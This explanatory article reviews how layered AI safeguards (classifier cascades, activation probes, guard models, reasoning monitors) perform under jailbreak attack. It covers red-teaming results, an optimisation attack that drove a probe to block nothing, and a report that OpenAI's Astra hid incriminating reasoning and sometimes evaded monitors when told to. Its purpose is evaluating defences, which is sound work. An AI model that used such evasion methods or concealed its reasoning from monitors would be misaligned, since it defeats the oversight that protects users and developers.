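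The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the original system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the test for the two cascades by replacing half the questions, giving participants sample questions with grading criteria, and raising the top reward to $35,000. Those changes probably made the attackers more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement. But the systems also guarded different Claude models, which could have affected the results in either direction.

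A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 exchanges per million. If 10 exchanges per million were dangerous, as in the earlier base-rate example, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct. A false alarm here denies a user one answer, so a company may accept that many false alarms when screening for weapons of mass destruction, but a refusal would be a poor basis for suspending an account.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the usual detail. The only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Participants had found four universal jailbreaks for the separate classifiers, after 27 hours on average, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

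No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade that drew out as much detail as an unguarded model gives. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is a reason for caution about the final system, because they report no comparable outside result for it, and its clean record comes from the kind of programme that had missed jailbreaks before.

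### Do probes and text classifiers make different mistakes?

The researchers also tested whether the probe and the text classifiers fail on different attacks. They used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming by people whose attempts were not used in training. They set the detectors' thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The probe alone outperformed the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging its scores with the larger classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores helped much less, even though that pair needs more computation.

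The probe and the larger text classifier also agreed less on how to rank the exchanges by score than the two text classifiers did. Anthropic concludes that the probe and the text classifier can each catch things the other can't.

This is reasonable evidence that the two detectors complement each other on a fixed set of attacks. But a rank correlation covers every exchange, including the many that both detectors catch easily, so it doesn't show how many attacks both miss. The researchers also chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it should. For the probe and the larger classifier, though, equal weights were close to the best choice.

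A more serious problem is that the attacks were already written. Given the earlier systems, the attackers were probably trying to get past text classifiers. If so, the probe had an advantage because nobody had tried to defeat it. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. The red-teaming of the final system supports this indirectly, since participants had to get past the probe or the combined score, but it doesn't show how well the probe would have done alone.

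### Measuring diversity under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested whether different safeguards fail on different attacks. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. The safeguards included an 8-billion-parameter guard model, linear probes on an early layer and a middle layer, and a filter that flags improbable text. For 100 harmful requests, a search program combined and revised framing sentences until the model gave a harmful answer.

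They measured overlap with φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes that is 0 when the outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. For two detectors that miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the same attacks,

joint misses = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

In the example of two detectors that each miss 10%, joint misses of 5% correspond to a φ of 0.44.

When the program attacked each safeguard separately, the correlations between safeguards other than the guard model were 0.49 to 0.65. Some requests are easier to get answered whatever protects the model, so even two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. After the researchers allowed for this, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. They found no pair of safeguards that clearly failed together more often than two runs of the attack did, but they stress that this doesn't mean the safeguards are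 independent.

A deployed system runs every detector on the same prompt, so the researchers also collected 800 finished attack prompts and ran each detector on all of them. The text filter and the early-layer probe had a perfect correlation of 1.0, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts. The guard model blocked 786.

The middle-layer probe's results are evidence against the idea that activations are hard to manipulate. The probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form but none of the 300 prompts that the program had optimised against it. These attacks lowered its score by 66 points on average. The probe was also weak against attacks that weren't aimed at it. It blocked only 30 of the 800 shared prompts, most of which the program had written to defeat other safeguards or an unguarded model.

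This doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because the attacks and the probes differed. The search program could check each candidate against the probe before choosing it, while Anthropic's participants had access only to the guarded model. Anthropic also trained its probe on synthetic exchanges that included jailbreaks, and the probe read every layer of a far more capable model. But Alotaibi and Ahmed do show that a probe's accuracy on plain requests is weak evidence of how much it will add under attack. If it blocks nothing under attack, it can't catch what the text classifier misses, however different their designs are.

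The guard model's strength also depended on the attack. The search program got successful attacks past it on 3% of attempts, while a language model that rewrote the requests did so on 19%, despite trying only about a thirtieth as many candidates. An estimate of joint misses based on one attack method could therefore be far too low for another.

### What happens when the parts work together

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards as a single system. Without the guard model, attacks on the other six together succeeded in 57.3% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for the best of the six alone, so combining them helped a little. Attacking each safeguard separately and counting only the requests on which every one failed gave an estimate of 47.3%, which was clearly too optimistic. None of the four pairs they attacked did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair alone.

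With the guard model included, the full system let through 2.3%, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. That difference is too small to show that the other six safeguards added anything.

The safeguards also increased refusals of harmless prompts. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, Vicuna alone refused 8%. Testing the safeguards separately suggested that at least one would cause a refusal on 60%, but the complete system refused 83%. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, and together they caused refusals that none had caused alone. The simple arithmetic for combined detectors would not have predicted these extra refusals, because it assumes that one detector doesn't change what the next one receives.

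These results come from older models with about 7 billion parameters, and several of the safeguards were weak under attack. On Llama 2, which has stronger safety training, the six-part system let through 6.3%, again more than the 1.3% expected from testing the parts separately. Its best single part let through 5.3%, so combining the parts did not help on that model.

### What developers deploy

OpenAI's main protection against biological misuse is a cascade of two models. A fast classifier determines whether content relates to biology, and a reasoning model then assesses the content that does, according to the 2025 GPT-5 system card quoted by Cunningham and colleagues.

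A topic classifier would work poorly as the final stage because it would block every biology student. As a first stage, it has an advantage over a harm detector because it doesn't have to identify the user's intent. If an attacker gives a dangerous request an innocent purpose, the conversation is still about biology, so the reasoning model will check it. To avoid that check, the attacker has to hide the subject itself. The disadvantage is that the second stage, which uses more compute, also has to process all legitimate biology conversations.

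OpenAI introduced a reasoning monitor for biological and chemical threats with its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s latest AI models have a new safeguard to prevent biorisks*, the monitor had a success rate of 98.7% in tests. OpenAI acknowledged that people may try new prompts after being blocked and said it would still need human monitoring. The figure is therefore closer to a detection rate on a fixed test than to a measure of what a persistent attacker could get past the monitor.

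OpenAI has since extended its safeguards to cybersecurity and added probes. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers" that monitor the two larger models in that family for sensitive subjects and can intervene while the model is writing. According to a summary of the card by NeuralTrust, a security company, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it. A topic classifier and a reasoning model also check conversations about biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI runs other automated systems that look for patterns across several conversations, which a detector that reads one exchange at a time could not find.

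OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of these models, block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. This figure leaves out how much harmful activity got through, so it isn't a detection rate. OpenAI concedes that the stricter safeguards can hinder harmless users, so some of the increase may be false alarms.

One published comparison suggests how much safeguards outside the model add to its own refusals. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced cybersecurity requests, The Next Web reports that Sol completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, says the 2.0% figure is for Sol with its system-level cyber guardrails removed. If that is right, the model's own refusals stopped 98% of the requests and the guardrails stopped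 about a quarter of the rest.

The outer safeguards matter most when a jailbreak has already overcome the model's refusals. This comparison doesn't isolate such cases, so it doesn't show that the safeguards are nearly useless. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests don't measure the safeguards' effect either, because the company runs them on the model without its production classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's worst result over a growing number of attempts, which is a good way to measure the effect of persistence, but those results are also for the model alone.

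With Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring all of the deployed model's tool use for signs that the model was acting against its instructions. OpenAI says this takes significant computation. Astra controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Monitors that all read the same written reasoning could then fail together, so adding a detector with a different input would be more useful than adding another of the same kind.

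One reason so few detection figures are public is security. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that the company withholds details that could help people get around its safeguards. This is sensible for descriptions of particular weaknesses. But overall rates at which detectors miss the same cases would probably help attackers much less, and outsiders need them to judge whether an extra layer improves detection.

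### Counting joint misses

To find out whether two detectors miss different things, researchers should run both on the same successful attacks and count how many are caught by both, by only one, and by neither. They should set both detectors' thresholds using the same sample of harmless traffic. The important number is q, the share of one detector's misses that the other also misses.

Anthropic may already have enough data for a first estimate of q. Its best probe missed about 100 (1.4%) of roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges. If the text classifier also missed 50 of those, q would be 50%, give or take about 10 percentage points.

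Attacks written before the test would give only part of the answer. Researchers should also collect attacks aimed at the probe alone, at the text classifier alone, and at both together, and calculate q for each set. If attacks aimed at either detector rarely get past the other, an attacker has to solve two separate problems, but the second detector adds little protection if one change of wording usually defeats both.

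Repeated attacks on the unguarded model would show how much of the overlap comes from requests that are easy to get answered anyway. The last step is to attack the complete system and compare it with the best single detector at the same false-positive rate and total cost. The costs must match because a developer could spend the money for a second detector on a larger version of the first.
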